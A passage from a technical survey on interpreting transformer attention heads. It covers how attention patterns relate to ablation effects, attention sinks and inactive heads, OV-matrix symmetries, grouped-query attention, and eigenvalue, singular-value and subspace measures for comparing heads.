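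For previous-token heads, the same researchers use only the query and key matrices, because they see these heads' function as attending to the preceding token. The usual definition of these heads includes nothing like the copying condition.

### Patterns and effects during training

If a head's pattern were a reliable sign of its function, the two should appear together as a model trains. Xu (2026) tested this in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*. Xu classified the heads of three finished models by selectivity, then measured the selectivity of the same heads at earlier checkpoints and ablated them there by setting their outputs to zero. As a control, Xu ablated five random sets of other heads, each with as many heads as the original set.

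Each z-score below is the change from ablating the chosen heads minus the average change from ablating five random sets of heads, all divided by the standard deviation of the five random results. If the chosen heads matter more than random ones, the z-score should be positive for loss and negative for accuracy.

| Model and training step | Class of heads | Tokens seen | Selectivity | Loss, z | Accuracy, z |
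|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 512 | Previous-token | 1 billion | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 1,000 | First-token | 2 billion | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMo 1B, 1,000 | First-token | 2 billion | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 5,000 | First-token | 20 billion | 4.6 | +2.4 | −8.4 |
| OLMoE, 100,000 | First-token | 419 billion | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 200,000 | First-token | 838 billion | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

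At step 512, Pythia's previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74, far above the cutoff of 30, yet ablating them did not hurt accuracy and even improved the loss. At step 1,000, the heads that would become OLMo's first-token heads had a selectivity of only 0.6, yet ablating them hurt accuracy much more than ablating random heads did. Xu argues that the attention pattern can't simply be a less sensitive measure of function, because it would then always appear after the function, and in Pythia it appeared first.

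The OLMo result is weaker than it looks. The loss hardly differed from that of the random controls, so the result depends on accuracy, which Xu considers the more reliable measure here. Xu also chose the heads by what they later became, so the ablation shows that they mattered at step 1,000, but not that they were already doing the job they do in the finished model.

The Pythia result doesn't have this problem, because the heads showed the attention pattern without the benefit. Perhaps no later component yet made good use of their output, just as a previous-token head in an induction circuit contributes nothing to copying until the induction head exists. Xu leaves the cause open, since this case differs from the others in both the class of head and the amount of training.

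In the last two rows, the selectivity of OLMoE's first-token heads rose sixfold between 419 and 838 billion tokens, while the damage from ablating them stayed about the same. Each standard deviation comes from only five random sets, so the z-scores are rough, but the sharper pattern evidently made little difference to how much the model relied on the heads.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found a related effect across whole models. They replaced each head's actual behaviour with its average behaviour for each vocabulary item, calculated over a large body of text. This discards whatever the head does in response to a particular text. Early in training, they could do this to every head in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters without changing the loss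 on real text. The original and the substitute began to diverge around the time induction appeared. So heads may already have recognisable patterns early in training, while the details of those patterns in any one text contribute little to the model's predictions.

### Attention sinks and inactive heads

The most common pattern, attention to a sink, is also the least informative. A sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives a lot of attention whatever the content. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (Ermakov, 2026) compared whole attention patterns with nine template shapes, such as diagonal bands and blocks, and labelled each pattern by its closest fit. On 20 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens, the sink shape was the closest fit for 69 percent of head–passage pairs in GPT-2, 67 percent in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 80 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

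Ermakov's method can reorder the tokens before comparing shapes, because the sink isn't always the first token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the sink was a later token in a quarter of the passages. Without reordering, the sink shape fitted fewer than 2 percent of the patterns in those passages. A score that looks only at the first token would also miss these sinks.

A class that contains most of a model's heads does little to sort them and makes other classes harder to find. In the larger models that Xu screened in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, at least 70 percent of heads fell into the first-token class. Labelling each head by its highest ratio would have hidden many of the induction heads, so Xu had to search all heads for one target at a time.

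Sinks are the hard case for sorting by pattern, since their value vectors are often so small that attending to them moves almost nothing. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the pattern with a sink score, the average attention that all positions give to the first token:

S_sink = (1/T) Σ_t A_{t,1}

In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, ablating any single head with a high sink score barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

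But a high sink score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a head to be inactive. A head can spread its attention over several positions that all have small value vectors, or it can attend mostly to the sink and still pick up something large from elsewhere. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, therefore compared measures of attention with measures of what a head carries. They tried six scores:

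- the average attention to the first token
- how concentrated the attention is, measured by its entropy
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output

Each score also had a version divided by the average for the head's layer, making 12 scores in total. The "output" is the weighted mixture of values, r_i, before W_O expands it.

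They tested the scores on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each MMLU question, they set the output of every head that a score marked as inactive to zero, so the heads they switched off could vary by question. On average, they could switch off more than 12 percent of heads while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. A head's average output length, relative to the layer, was the best guide to whether they could remove it, ranking first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. Relying on attention to the first token would have missed more than 7 percent of the inactive heads.

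The scores marked partly different sets of heads. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score to mark about 10 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores with the most overlap shared 58 percent of the heads that either one marked.

A head that is inactive on one text may be active on another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues found that whether removing a head from Llama-2-7B affected the loss could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. In many cases, then, the sink pattern is probably what heads with quite different functions show when they are inactive. Adam Scherlis describes an example from two-layer models in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Researchers at Redwood Research replaced an induction head's attention with a rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65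 percent of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. On text without repetition, a head following this rule would look like a pure sink head.

This may also explain why ablating a single sink head has so little effect in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, while ablating OLMoE's first-token heads together hurts accuracy in Xu's experiment. A group of heads that usually attend to the first token can include several that are important on some inputs, and other heads may compensate when only one is removed. But the two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't confirm this explanation.

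### Weighting attention by what it moves

One can correct an attention pattern for small values without giving up the pattern altogether. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length, or norm, of the transformed vector that it carries:

N_ij = A_ij ‖W_OV x_j‖

Each position contributes one vector to the sum that makes up a head's output, and N_ij is the length of that vector. A sink that receives 95 percent of the attention but has a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.095. Another position with 5 percent of the attention and a transformed vector of length 4 contributes 0.2, about twice as much.

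The correction changes the result even for the simple head in the earlier "the cat sat" example. Its attention weights were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and its values were 3, 1 and 4. Since W_O stretches all three values equally, the contributions are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.8 to 0.4. "Cat" received 80 percent of the attention but supplied 53 percent of the total length, while "sat" received 10 percent and supplied 27 percent.

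Norm weighting distinguishes an active head from a copy whose output matrix is zero. But it discards direction, so reversing the sign of W_O leaves every N_ij unchanged. Large contributions from two positions can also cancel, leaving a small output. And a short vector may matter more than a long one if later components are more sensitive to its direction.

Adler and colleagues compare whole output vectors, which preserves their direction. They rank heads by how far their outputs depart from the expected average, and they split this departure into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual values. Heads that earlier studies had linked to learning from context ranked near the top, as did heads that track position. The ranking finds heads that respond to their context, but two heads with equally large departures could still be doing different things.

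### Where pattern labels help

Pattern labels are most useful as a first filter, because ablation takes a separate run of the model for each head. The labels can also describe attention very accurately. When the Redwood researchers replaced a previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token, they recovered 99 percent of the loss difference. They left the head's value and output matrices in place, so the test confirms where the head attends but doesn't show what information it moves.

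Attention scores are also useful for following a known kind of head through training. Chen and colleagues tracked one induction head in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model by measuring its attention score and how much the logit of the correct token fell when they ablated the head. Both measures rose over the same period and responded the same way when the researchers added or removed influential training texts. In that case the attention score was a good stand-in for the head's effect, but the researchers had already identified the head as an induction head, and larger models may behave differently.

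Attention patterns are also reasonable to use for comparing models. Ermakov divided the layers of three models into ten bands by relative depth, and in eight of the bands the most common shape was the same in all three models. Block shapes dominated the first band and sinks dominated most of the rest. Heads usually labeled as sinks got that label on 96 to 99 percent of passages. Other heads got their usual label on only 64 to 74 percent, so a researcher who labels a non-sink head from a single passage will often get a different label on the next one.

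Even cruder information about attention can suggest which heads to test. In the closure study, Xu recorded only each head's largest attention weight on each text, grouped heads whose attention became focused on the same texts, and ablated one group at a time. Ablating any of four groups from Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B made the models perform worse. For example, ablating ten heads in OLMo 1B cut accuracy on natural text from 27.8 to 10.4 percent and raised the loss by 1.44, while ablating ten random heads slightly lowered the loss. Ablating a fifth group, 22 heads in OLMoE, instead lowered the loss by 0.65 on the kind of text where Xu had found the group and by 1.25 on the other texts. Xu therefore treats a group found from attention alone as a proposal to be tested by ablation.

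## The combined output-value matrix and what it reveals

A head's attention scores do not depend on its value and output matrices, W_V and W_O. Plotting either matrix alone reveals very little, because its entries depend on an arbitrary choice of internal coordinates. The product of the two, called the OV matrix, is the same for any choice of coordinates.

### Why the value and output matrices have no separate meaning

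Take any invertible matrix M with d_head rows and columns. Replace W_V by M W_V and W_O by W_O M⁻¹. Every value v_j becomes M v_j, and because mixing is linear, every mixture r_i becomes M r_i. The new output matrix then undoes the change:

(W_O M⁻¹)(M r_i) = W_O r_i

The head writes exactly what it wrote before, and the product (W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) is still W_O W_V.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts how much freedom this leaves. M contains d_head² numbers, so each head has that many degrees of freedom in W_V and W_O that don't affect its output. GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 numbers and 12 heads per layer, each with d_head = 64. One head's W_V and W_O together hold 98,304 numbers, which include 4,096 of these degrees of freedom. That is only 1 in 24, but M can change every entry of both matrices, because it can rotate, reorder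 or stretch the value vector in any way.

The choice of M can therefore change the length of a value vector without changing what the head does. Some of the scores that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used to find inactive heads depend on that length. Kobayashi and colleagues instead use the length of W_OV x_j, which does not depend on M.

The freedom also matters in practice. In the retraining experiment by Tran and colleagues, pairing the heads correctly still left 62 to 91 percent of the original rise in loss between the two retrained layers. When the researchers also chose the best M for each pair, and the corresponding matrix for queries and keys, only 7 to 12 percent remained, so much of the apparent distance between the layers came from differences in internal coordinates.

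The choice of M does not affect the read subspace (the residual-stream directions spanned by the rows of W_V) or the write subspace (the directions spanned by the columns of W_O).

The order of the heads is arbitrary too, because their outputs add. A layer of 12 heads has about 479 million equivalent orderings. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this permutation symmetry alongside the invertible changes within each head. If a model adds a bias b_V to every value, the head adds the constant vector W_O b_V at every position, because its attention weights sum to 1. The layer's output bias could supply the same vector, so Morrow counts the value bias as redundant.

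Queries and keys have a similar symmetry in the original design. Replacing W_Q by N W_Q and W_K by N⁻ᵀ W_K, where N⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of N, leaves every score unchanged. Rotary position encoding puts a rotation between the two matrices, so N cancels only if it commutes with that rotation at every distance. Tran and colleagues show that this limits N to rotating and scaling separate pairs of coordinates. For a head of dimension 64, this reduces the number of free parameters in N from 4,096 to 64. Rotary encoding does not reduce the freedom in W_V and W_O.

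*GaugeQuant* (2026) uses only the value–output freedom to make weights easier to store at low precision, because the rotations that remain for queries and keys have too few adjustable angles to be useful. In a rotary model, a pair of query coordinates has a definite meaning because it rotates at its own rate with distance, but a single value coordinate still has no meaning on its own.

### A large matrix of low rank

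In GPT-2 small, W_OV has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. But its rank, the number of independent directions in which the output can vary, is at most 64, because the head computes its output from a vector of 64 numbers. The OV matrix in the earlier worked example has rank 1, since its second row, [−6 −2], is −2 times its first, [3 1].

Because the matrix has low rank, the head reads only a small part of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, at least 704 of the 768 dimensions lie outside its read subspace. Adding any vector from those dimensions at the attended position wouldn't change what the head writes, provided its attention weights stayed fixed. The head can also write only to a fixed subspace of at most 64 dimensions, whatever the text.

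The read and write subspaces can be completely different. A head may read a word's identity from the directions where the model first stored it and write that identity into directions reserved for "the previous word". This is roughly what a previous-token head in an induction circuit needs to do, and it causes problems for some of the measures below.

### Merging and splitting heads

Suppose heads a and b are in the same layer and have the same attention pattern A on some text. Their outputs add, and the sum factors:

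(A ⊗ W_a) x + (A ⊗ W_b) x = (A ⊗ (W_a + W_b)) x

Here W_a and W_b are the two OV matrices. The right-hand side is the output of a single head with pattern A. To build that head, stack the two value matrices on top of each other and put the two output matrices side by side:

W_a + W_b = [W_O,a W_O,b] [W_V,a ; W_V,b]

In GPT-2 small, the merged head would have 128-dimensional value vectors and an OV matrix of rank at most 128. If the two heads are identical, the sum of their OV matrices is 2W_a, which has rank at most 64. If one OV matrix is the negative of the other, the sum is zero and the pair has no effect.

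A head can also be split into smaller ones. Each column of W_O times the corresponding row of W_V is a matrix of rank 1, and W_OV is the sum of all 64 of these products. One head therefore does exactly what 64 smaller heads would do if they all had its attention pattern and carried one number each.

Two heads with the same pattern can also divide the information they carry differently without changing their combined output. Any invertible 128-by-128 matrix can be inserted between the stacked matrices along with its inverse, which cancels it, and most such matrices mix the two heads. Suppose one head carries the spelling of the previous word and the other carries its part of speech. The heads in a different pair could each carry a blend of both while writing the same total. On texts where the patterns agree, no measurement of the layer's output would distinguish the two pairs. Tran and colleagues'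 theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that the heads' QK products are distinct.

So the number of heads that share a pattern depends partly on d_head. A statement such as "this layer has four previous-token heads" describes how the architecture divides up the weights. If the four patterns were identical, only the sum of the four OV matrices would affect the model's output. Dividing the rank of that sum by 64 and rounding up gives the smallest number of ordinary heads that could produce the same output. I expect this number to be four in many cases, since trained matrices seldom have exactly reduced rank.

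 In practice, the useful question is how many directions of the sum are large enough to matter.

Real patterns match only approximately, and merging then leaves an error:

A_a ⊗ W_a + A_b ⊗ W_b = A_a ⊗ (W_a + W_b) + (A_b − A_a) ⊗ W_b

The last term is small when the patterns are close, unless W_b produces very long vectors at the positions where they differ. Its size can also vary greatly from one set of texts to another.

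Heads in different layers don't merge in this way, because the later head reads what the earlier one wrote. With frozen patterns, and ignoring everything else in the model, two heads with the same A in consecutive layers give

(1 + A ⊗ W_b)(1 + A ⊗ W_a) = 1 + A ⊗ (W_a + W_b) + A² ⊗ W_b W_a

The extra term acts like a third head with the pattern A² and the OV matrix W_b W_a. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, A² attends two tokens back. They often see heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already supply whatever is useful from that position. In the two-layer model they studied, though, virtual heads had little effect on the loss.

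### Heads that share a value matrix

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix but keep their own query and output matrices. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 heads per layer and four value matrices, so seven heads share each one. The OV matrix of head i in group g is

W_OV,i = W_O,i W_V,g

All seven heads have exactly the same read subspace, and they can differ only in where they attend and what they write. They also share one choice of M, because a change to the shared value matrix must be undone in all seven output matrices. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) therefore aligns two models with a single value–output rotation per group.

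Heads in one group share a value matrix, so if two of them have the same pattern, their sum is A ⊗ (W_O,a + W_O,b) W_V,g. The combined output-value matrix still has rank at most d_head, so one head of ordinary size could replace both. Elhage and colleagues explain why heads with the same pattern exist in standard attention by noting that a second head can carry more information from the same place. That explanation doesn't apply within a group, because both heads receive the same value vector.

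Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that grouping also makes a model's circuits easier to find. The study compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks:

- naming the recipient when one of two people mentioned in a sentence gives the other something
- continuing repeated random tokens, as an induction head does
- recalling facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France

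Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, starting with those whose removal hurt performance most, until performance had fallen by 80 percent. The fact counts below include only facts that every model in the family could recall.

| Model | Heads per value matrix | Recipient | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
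| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the induction task, so its entry for that task means little. For the other models, the contrast looks dramatic, and Venkatesh concludes that architecture is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is.

But the two families' counts use different units. As Venkatesh notes in an appendix, ablating a shared value head disables every query head that depends on it, so one ablation removes six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 but only one in Pythia. The recipient task therefore takes six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 and only two to five in Pythia, which reverses the result. On induction, six ablations could remove as many as 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, more than the 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models. The gap remains on the shared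 facts, but on the facts that each model knew individually, Pythia-6.9B needed only four ablations.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for recipients and facts were in the first layer, and a single ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables half the heads there. That could impair performance on almost any task. The control ablations that did no harm were in other layers, so they don't rule this out. Venkatesh also reports a sudden change in factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but gives the count for the smallest model as eight in one place and one in another. Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models trained with and without grouping could isolate the effect of grouping, because the model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe.

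The study shows that ablation needs care in grouped models, because zeroing a shared value vector affects every head that uses it. To test a single head, a researcher has to remove that head's own mixture r_i or its output.

### Reading an OV matrix through the vocabulary

The most direct way to read an OV matrix is through the table of token pairs described earlier, which is the product of three matrices:

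W_U W_OV W_E

W_E turns a token into its starting vector, and W_U, the model's final matrix, turns a residual vector into logits. In the combined matrix, each column corresponds to an attended token and each row to a token whose logit changes.

Elhage and colleagues searched these tables for large entries in one-layer models and found behaviour that attention patterns alone would not have explained. " Ralph" with a space in front is usually a single token, but without the space it is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads, for example, attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". The attention pattern shows that the head has found a matching name, but the OV matrix is needed to see that the head supplies the missing piece instead of repeating the whole name.

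The table is exact only when the attended position still holds the original token vector and the head's output goes only to W_U. In deeper models, earlier layers have changed the input and later layers process the output. Early heads are therefore the hardest to interpret from this table. A previous-token head may carry a token's identity perfectly but write it into directions that barely affect the logits through W_U, so its table looks like noise.

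For such a head, the solution is to replace W_U with the component that actually reads it. If an induction head in a later layer uses the information in its keys, the relevant table is

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E

where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. An entry of this table shows how strongly one token, as the current token, attends to a position that follows another. Large values on the diagonal mean that the induction head looks for positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. This requires knowing which component does the reading, and there may be several.

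Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found the same limits in GPT-2 small. They projected each token's output vector onto a head's write subspace and listed the tokens with the longest projections. Counting layers and heads from 0, head 4 in layer 9 gave personal pronouns, head 5 in layer 8 gave punctuation such as "?" and "!", and head 6 in layer 10 gave many words about politics. Heads in early layers were harder to interpret. Even the clear lists are only suggestive. The researchers tried to check them by measuring which tokens each head promoted across a large body of web text, but they got no meaningful interpretation because most of the text was unrelated to the listed tokens.

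### Eigenvalues and copying

The token table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to look for a single number that would show whether a head copies. If M is the table and M v = λ v for some combination of tokens v, then attending to v changes the logits of those same tokens in proportion to λ. A positive λ means the tokens in v raise their own logits as a group. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives 1 if they are all positive and −1 if they are all negative. A random matrix should score about 0.

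The calculation takes little compute, despite the size of the table. The products PQ and QP always have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so one can compute the table's non-zero eigenvalues from the reordered product W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 by 64. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the tables. In a two-layer model, the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both their OV tables and the tables that match their keys with previous-token heads.

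A perfect score still doesn't guarantee that a head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Change in logit 2 | −3 | 4 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its score is (1 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 1. Yet attending to token 1 lowers that token's own logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues say positive eigenvalues show that a matrix copies "on average". The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so attending to a token raises its own logit on average, but not for every token.

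The opposite mistake is probably more important for previous-token heads. Suppose a head reads along a direction p and writes along a direction q at right angles to it, so that W_OV = q pᵀ. The head transmits the input's component along p, but every eigenvalue of W_OV is zero. Eigenvalues detect copying only when the input and output use the same directions, or when W_E and W_U translate between them. A head that copies information into a separate subspace for later heads can therefore get a score near zero.

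Other heads copy properties instead of tokens. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often found heads that carry some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Whether these count as copying heads depends on how one defines copying, and the researchers do not think any one of their measures settles the question.

### Singular directions

Singular value decomposition keeps the input and output directions apart. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

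W_OV = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

The k-th piece measures how much of the direction v_k is present at the attended position, multiplies that amount by the strength σ_k, and writes the result along u_k. The v_k are at right angles to each other, as are the u_k. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 pieces. The head that reads along p and writes along q had no non-zero eigenvalues, but it has one clear singular direction.

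Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used this decomposition to ask which pieces of a head a task depends on. They first folded the biases into the matrix by giving the input an extra coordinate fixed at 1. Since a layer's output bias belongs to no single head, they divided it equally among the heads. They gave each piece a mask between 0 and 1. A piece with a mask of 1 works normally, while one with a mask of 0 receives its input from a slightly altered prompt that calls for a different answer. They trained the masks, but not the model, to keep the predictions close to the original model's while turning off as many pieces as possible.

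A small share of the directions was enough to stay close to the model's original behaviour on three tasks, including the recipient task. Some heads contained several overlapping subfunctions on different directions, though earlier work had treated them as having one job, such as moving a name to the end of the sentence. In a pronoun task, some directions consistently pushed towards "he" or "she", and scaling the activity along them changed the model's prediction. Two heads could therefore share an attention pattern but only some directions, which a single label such as "same" or "different" would hide.

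Ahmad and colleagues admit that some directions remain hard to interpret. The reason may be partly mathematical, since singular directions have to be at right angles even if a head's subfunctions are not. When two strengths σ are equal, the directions are not unique, because any rotation within the pair gives an equally valid decomposition. When the strengths are close, a small change to the weights can turn the directions a long way. A large σ also shows only that a head would amplify a direction if it were present, and that direction may rarely occur in ordinary text.

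In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) decomposed QK matrices, not OV matrices, in GPT-2 small and asked which of a head's 64 directions accounted for its attention score on a particular pair of tokens. Usually 20 or fewer did, and often only two or three. Which ones mattered depended on the input, so identifying them required text as well as the weights.

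### Direct attribution to the logits

Olsson and colleagues' copying score used a head's direct effect, meaning what its output on a particular text adds to the logits. For token t at position i, this is the t-th entry of

W_U W_O r_i = Σ_j A_ij W_U W_OV x_j

The sum on the right also splits the effect among the attended positions. Elhage and colleagues used this "logit effect" to show that induction heads raise the logit of the correct next token in a passage from *Harry Potter*. The calculation uses the actual residual vectors, so we don't have to assume that the attended position still holds the original token vector.

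Like the token table, the output side leaves out everything that later layers do with the head's output. A previous-token head whose output is used only by an induction head may have no direct effect on the logits, even though removing it would destroy the prediction. A long output vector also doesn't imply a large direct effect. The head in the earlier worked example wrote (1.5, −3). If a token's row in W_U is (2, 1), the head directly changes that token's logit by 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−3) = 0.

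Heads' contributions to the logits need two corrections before they can be compared. First, only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Second, the final layer normalisation divides by a scale that depends on the whole residual vector. Researchers usually hold that scale fixed, which lets the heads' contributions be added together but ignores any effect a head has by changing the scale. Even after these corrections, two heads with equal OV matrices can have different direct effects because they attend to different positions, so direct attribution measures the attention pattern and the OV circuit together.

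### Comparing two heads

Since internal coordinates are arbitrary, a comparison should give the same answer for every choice of M. The simplest measure that does so treats each OV matrix as a long list of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between the lists:

cos(W_a, W_b) = tr(W_aᵀ W_b) / (‖W_a‖ ‖W_b‖)

The trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The cosine is 1 for matrices that differ only by a positive factor and −1 for matrices that differ only by a negative factor.

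Like the eigenvalue calculation, this one can be done with small matrices, because moving a factor from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the trace. It can change the norm, however. A bug in the software used by Elhage and colleagues moved factors around inside a norm, which distorted a diagram of how strongly the heads in their two-layer model feed into one another. The corrected diagram showed additional connections. For example, two induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

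A different approach compares the subspaces. The Projection Kernel, which Yamagiwa and colleagues apply to attention heads, measures the overlap between two subspaces S and S′ of equal dimension:

PK(S, S′) = Σ_k cos² θ_k = ‖UᵀU′‖²

The θ_k are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in S and any direction in S′, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. U and U′ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces. If each subspace is spanned by axes from the same perpendicular set, the kernel counts the axes they share. For heads in GPT-2 small, the kernel ranges from 0 to 64.

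Two random subspaces also overlap somewhat. Their expected overlap is d_head²/d_model, which is 64²/768, or about 5.3, and the researchers' formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. An overlap of 8 out of 64 would be far above chance, although it looks small. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using this comparison as a strict significance test, because even the trained weights closest to the random baseline have a noticeably different spread.

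The measures can disagree even in the smallest case. Let head a be the one from the worked example, with W_V = [3 1] and W_O = (1, −2). Head b has the same output matrix but W_V = [1 3]. Their OV matrices are

W_a = [3 1 ; −6 −2] and W_b = [1 3 ; −2 −6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 3 + 3 + 12 + 12 = 30. The squared entries of each matrix add up to 50, so the cosine is 30/50 = 0.6. Both heads write along the same line, so the overlap of their write subspaces is 1, the maximum here. The read directions (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 6/10, so the overlap of the read subspaces is 0.6² = 0.36.

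Suppose the attended positions always hold the vector (1, 1). Both heads compute a value of 4 and write (4, −8), so their outputs are identical. If the positions always hold (1, −1), the values are 2 and −2, so the heads write opposite vectors.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine of the OV matrices | 0.6 |
| Overlap of write subspaces | 1 |
| Overlap of read subspaces | 0.36 |
| Cosine of outputs when every input is (1, 1) | 1 |
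| Cosine of outputs when every input is (1, −1) | −1 |
| Cosine of outputs over (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.85 |

The last row uses the three residual vectors of "the cat sat", from which head a computes the values 3, 1 and 4 and head b computes 1, 3 and 4. Since both write along the same line, the cosine is (3 + 3 + 16)/26 = 0.85.

To weight by data in general, let C be the average of x xᵀ over the residual vectors in some set of texts, and use

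tr(W_a C W_bᵀ) / √(tr(W_a C W_aᵀ) · tr(W_b C W_bᵀ))

If C is the identity matrix, meaning that all directions are equally common and uncorrelated, this is the ordinary cosine. The correction probably matters in real models, because the residual stream is far from uniform. Elhage and colleagues found, for example, that token vectors in wide models occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. An unweighted comparison gives equal weight to a direction that never occurs and one that occurs in every sentence. The drawback of weighting is that the answer depends on the texts, as in the earlier headline example.

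Subspace overlap misses other differences between heads. Reversing the sign of W_O changes the cosine in the example from 0.6 to −0.6 but leaves both overlaps unchanged. The overlaps also don't show which input direction maps to which output direction. Two heads could have the same 64-dimensional input subspace and the same 64-dimensional output subspace but map one to the other in unrelated ways.

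The Projection Kernel may be better at showing which heads feed which. For this, it compares the subspace an earlier head writes to with the subspace a later head's query, key or value matrix reads from. Elhage and colleagues had used a composition score, which is the norm of the product of two heads' matrices divided by the norms of the separate matrices. That score gives extra weight to directions with large singular values. In a two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the kernel clearly linked both leading previous-token heads to the top induction head, while the composition score clearly linked only one.

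They also tested the measures on GPT-2 small, where 36 of the 144 heads have labels connected with the recipient task. They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and scored how early the labelled heads appeared, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one roughly 0.25. The kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. But when they compared one head's output matrix with a later head's value matrix, the kernel scored 0.289, behind a method called Procrustes similarity at 0.428.

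A harder test was whether heads with the same label have overlapping subspaces of the same type, such as two write subspaces or two key subspaces. The kernel again did best, with an average of 0.047 against 0.013 for the composition score. Pairs with the same label are very rare (15 of the 10,296 pairs consist of two induction heads), so 0.047 is well above chance. But most of the highest-ranked pairs had different labels or none. The average also includes queries and keys, so it doesn't show how much the value and output matrices contribute.

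Grouped-query attention also complicates the comparison because some heads share a value matrix. In a model with 64-number values, those heads have a read overlap of exactly 64 out of 64, regardless of their output matrices. Their OV circuits can differ only in those output matrices.

Comparing heads from separately trained models requires aligning their residual streams. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) find one rotation of the whole stream, apply it to every QK and OV product in one model, and pair the heads whose products are closest. With the pairing fixed, they train the remaining internal transformations of both models to keep the loss low on the line between them. The rise in WikiText loss along this line nearly vanished for language models with 160 million parameters and was small for models with billions.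 This result goes further than the one Tran and colleagues got by retraining entire models. It suggests that independently trained models are more alike than their raw weights are, but low loss along the line is a property of whole models and doesn't prove that each pair of matched heads does the same job.

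## Heads that attend alike and write differently

Comparing OV matrices can show that two heads write different things, but not whether the difference affects a model's predictions. It clearly does in GPT-2 small, where two groups of heads attend to the same name, and one group raises that name's logit while the other lowers it.

### Name movers and negative name movers

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does the recipient task mentioned earlier, where the right way to finish "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the recipient's name minus that of the giver's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the recipient's name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them.

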